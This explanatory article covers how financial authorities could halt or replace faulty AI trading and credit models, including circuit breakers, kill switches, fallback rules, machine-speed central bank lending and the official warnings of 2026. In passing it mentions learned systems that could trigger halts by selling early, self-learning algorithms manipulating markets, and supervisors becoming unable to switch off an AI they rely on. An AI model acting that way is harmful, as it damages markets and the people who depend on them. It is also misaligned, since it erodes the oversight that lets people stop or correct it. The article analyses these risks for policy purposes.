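Exchanges in the United States stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the trading day. If it falls 20%, they stop trading for the rest of the day. The rule doesn't depend on what caused the fall, so it works the same way for a faulty model, a war or a pandemic.

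The 7% rule paused trading on four days in March 2020. On 16 March the index still ended 12% down, so the pause did not end the selling. It may have slowed the selling, since the index never reached the 13% level, but this can't be confirmed because nobody can observe the same day without the pause.

China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour, including the pause, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Economists suspect a magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt approaching hurry to sell before it begins and so trigger it. A learned system could learn to do the same if selling just before a halt had led to better returns in its training data, although there have been few halts to learn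 from.

Exchanges also can't stop what happens elsewhere. If shares stop trading, a fund that needs cash may sell bonds or cryptocurrencies instead. Bank deposits don't trade on an exchange, so the nearest equivalent to a trading halt is for a government to close the banks or limit withdrawals. In 2015, Greece closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. These measures prevented a collapse but badly hurt people and businesses that needed their money.

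### Stopping only the AI systems

Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to slow or halt all trading when defective AI models are causing a collapse. She raised this as one of several questions that simulations could explore, without proposing a design. The Bank of England is working on such simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the BIS. Breeden also mentioned checking whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

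A trading halt that applied to everyone would be an ordinary circuit breaker, while one that applied only to AI systems would require a definition of those systems. EU firms must know which algorithm sent each order, but that doesn't show whether the algorithm learned its strategy from data. An authority would also need to tell within minutes whether a model was faulty or was responding correctly to bad news.

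The main objection is that stopping many systems at once removes liquidity, so sellers cannot find buyers at a reasonable price. The American flash crash of 6 May 2010 supports this, although one stop that day seems to have worked. Prices of shares and share futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) collapsed within minutes that afternoon. The futures exchange's software then paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. But many firms had programmed their own systems to stop trading after unusual price moves, and once those firms stopped buying, some shares traded at a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

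The pause in futures trading stopped both buying and selling, whereas in individual shares many buyers left while sell orders kept arriving. Stopping only AI systems would help if they were doing most of the selling, but it would make the fall worse if they were doing most of the buying.

The forced-sale example, in which each point of price fall led one fund to cause a further fall of 0.45 points, gives an idea of how much worse. Suppose AI systems normally do 60% of the buying and an authority stops them all. If the remaining buyers can absorb only 40% as much, each sale lowers the price 2.5 times as far, and the further fall is

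0.45 / 0.4 = 1.125 points.

Each round of selling is now larger than the one before. A fund whose sales would have added only about 0.8 points to the fall can now start a collapse on its own.

An authority would therefore need to know who is buying and who is selling before it stops the AI systems. Without that information, briefly stopping the whole market is safer than stopping only the AI systems. A pause doesn't create buyers, but it gives people time to find out what happened and banks time to arrange loans for funds that would otherwise have to sell.

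### Simpler rules and systems that nobody can switch off

A bank that turns off its credit model still has to decide which loans to make. A simple option is to keep using the model's predictions but lower the cut-off. The bank in the loan example normally lends when the predicted chance of default is below 9.1%. If it suspects that every applicant's true chance has doubled, it can lend only when the prediction is below about 4.5%.

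How suspicious the bank should be depends on the applicant. For one whom the model rates at 6%, lending gains £204 if the model is right and loses £192 if the chance of default has doubled. Refusing is better when the chance that it has doubled is above

204 / (204 + 192) ≈ 52%.

Lending to an applicant rated at 8% would bring the bank a gain of £72 or a loss of £456, so refusing is better when the chance of the loss is above about 14%. The bank should therefore tighten lending in stages. At the first warning signs, it should refuse only the riskiest applicants it used to accept, and refuse safer ones only if the evidence gets stronger.

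A simple rule can fail in the same way as the model it replaces, especially if both rely on clean payment records, which payment holidays have made uninformative. If all banks tighten lending at once, they may also cause the defaults they fear. The replacement also has to work when needed. On 1 October 2020, a hardware fault hit the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the automatic switch to the backup failed, and the exchange stayed closed all day.

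Danielsson and Uthemann warn that authorities may become unable to turn off an AI system. They come to trust it on routine tasks and give it more important ones, until it performs functions that nobody else can. An authority would also probably use one system for all its supervisory decisions, so a mistake would affect every bank under its supervision instead of the few affected by one supervisor's mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the authority needs to plan for this.

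The warning that the system can't be turned off is persuasive if there is no backup, but "can't" here means that stopping would do too much harm, and a backup can reduce that harm. Suppose leaving a faulty system on for a day causes 40 units of harm, and turning it off causes 10 whether or not it is faulty. Turning it off is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10/40, or 25%. If a tested backup reduces the harm from stopping to 2, the threshold falls to 5%. The backup therefore makes it easier to stop the system at the first doubts, when stopping helps most.

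Manual backups get worse if nobody uses them, because the staff who once did the work leave and their replacements have never done it without the system. An authority could hold regular days on which supervisors work without AI, much as exchanges rehearse moving to a second site. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, recommends that authorities map which firms depend on the same AI providers and plan for outages that affect many of them at once. A bank whose main and backup systems use the same company's model might lose both in one failure.

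### Links between authorities and firms

Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking authorities' systems to firms' systems. The links would be useful for joint stress tests, and in a crisis an authority could also use them to ask how firms would react to a particular rescue. If the answers showed that lending £20 billion would stop most of the planned sales, the authority would not have to lend £50 billion to be safe. The exchange might take seconds, but the authority would need longer to decide whether to believe the answers.

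An authority could go much further and send instructions through the links, such as telling funds to halve the speed of their selling. A fund that obeyed could lose money by selling more slowly, and its investors would ask who was responsible. The authority would need a clear legal power to give such an order, and someone would have to decide beforehand whether the authority had to compensate the fund.

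Attackers could also target the links. Danielsson and Uthemann note that hostile states or criminals could time an attack for when markets were already fragile, or create a cash shortage themselves to make the attack more damaging. An attacker who took over the links could send every firm a false report of stress. A link that only collects answers is safer than one that can send instructions, but even a false question might trigger selling by firms' systems.

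If a financial authority and the firms it supervises get their models from the same company, the authority may miss the same risks as the firms. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different systems from those firms and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

### Central bank support at machine speed

According to Infobae, Barr warned in his speech that customers' AI agents could move deposits as soon as they detected a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank. If many customers used similar agents, a run could take minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can intervene.

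Bank runs are already fast without automated agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The two amounts together were about four-fifths of its deposits. The bank had not arranged enough collateral with the Federal Reserve to borrow what it needed, and regulators closed it on 10 March. Faster lending would have helped only if the bank had arranged the collateral beforehand.

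How much a fast decision helps depends on how quickly the funds sell. In the simple forced-sale formula with two funds, a 1% shock leads to further falls of 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, bringing the total to 10%. The formula overstates the fall, but it shows the effect of delay. Suppose the central bank buys half of everything the funds sell, which halves the effect of each round on the next. The total fall is 1.8% if it acts from the start, 4.6% if it waits for four rounds, and 8.9% if it waits for 19. A central bank that needs four days to decide can therefore still prevent more than half of the damage if each round takes a day, but one that needs a 20-minute meeting can prevent very little if each round takes a minute.

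Existing central bank facilities still depend on human decisions. In September 2022 the Bank of England announced purchases of British government bonds five days after the crisis in pension funds' bond holdings began, and bought about £19 billion. In January 2025 it opened a facility that can lend to pension funds and insurers in a similar crisis, but the Bank has to decide to activate it. Daníelsson's 2025 proposal that central banks commit to intervene at fixed trigger points would remove the delay in deciding.

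An automatic trigger for central bank intervention has to use a price, and prices can be wrong, as Binance's price for USDe was in the crypto crash of October 2025. A central bank that relied on one exchange's price could spend billions in response to a fault at that exchange. Requiring confirmation from prices in several markets would reduce the risk but slow the response.

Traders could also take advantage of a promise to buy. If the central bank commits to buying bonds at 95 and new information shows they are worth 85, every holder will sell to it and it will lose 10 on each. Lending against bonds is safer. If the central bank lends 80 against each bond, it loses money only if the borrower fails and the bond is worth less than 80. A program could probably make such loans within seconds, on terms officials had set in advance. Measures that need new legal powers or a minister's approval,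 such as the Federal Reserve's bond purchases in 2020, could not be automatic.

### What officials have asked for in 2026

The official positions of 2026 mostly concern monitoring and testing AI. Adrian recommends that central banks monitor AI-driven strategies more closely, identify where many firms could trade in the same direction, and run stress tests that reflect how fast AI systems react to each other. He wants these measures to complement the usual requirements for capital and cash. He also advises authorities to use AI to support supervisors' judgment, not to replace it. These recommendations are addressed to the IMF's members, who don't have to follow them.

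In Britain the debate has been about whether the authorities are moving too slowly. In January, parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April, saying it was already testing AI risks through scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Breeden's June speech was a change of position but created no new rule. For years before it, officials had insisted that existing rules were sufficient, according to Seers (2026).

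CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports Barr's concern that reliance on AI models could make traders act alike and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. His speech, which also covered bank runs, gave his own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

Many official warnings about AI concern other dangers. Breeden said cyberattacks were her most immediate concern. She suggested that banks might need completely separate backup systems, or a way for one institution to take over another's basic functions during an attack, as Ukraine's banks have planned to do since 2022. Although she raised these measures because of cyberattacks, they could also help a bank that had to switch off a faulty model. In November, the European Central Bank's vice president, Boris Vujčić, cited changes in how AI companies raise money, dependence on a few technology providers and cyber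 threats, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Of these, only the dependence on a few providers directly affects whether many firms' models could fail together.

AI company valuations are a separate worry. Barr said that the seven largest AI firms would probably have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He warned that a sharp reversal in AI investment could force heavily indebted hedge funds to sell assets. A kill switch on a trading model would not reduce the debt, though a circuit breaker could pause the selling. The crash might also be so unlike the trading models' training data that they failed too.

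In the Federal Reserve's November survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that they cited cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and the possibility that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the survey had only 23 respondents, so 87% is 20 people. The accompanying Federal Reserve report warned that similar trading models could move together under stress, but the 87% figure doesn't show how many of those 20 people were worried about that.
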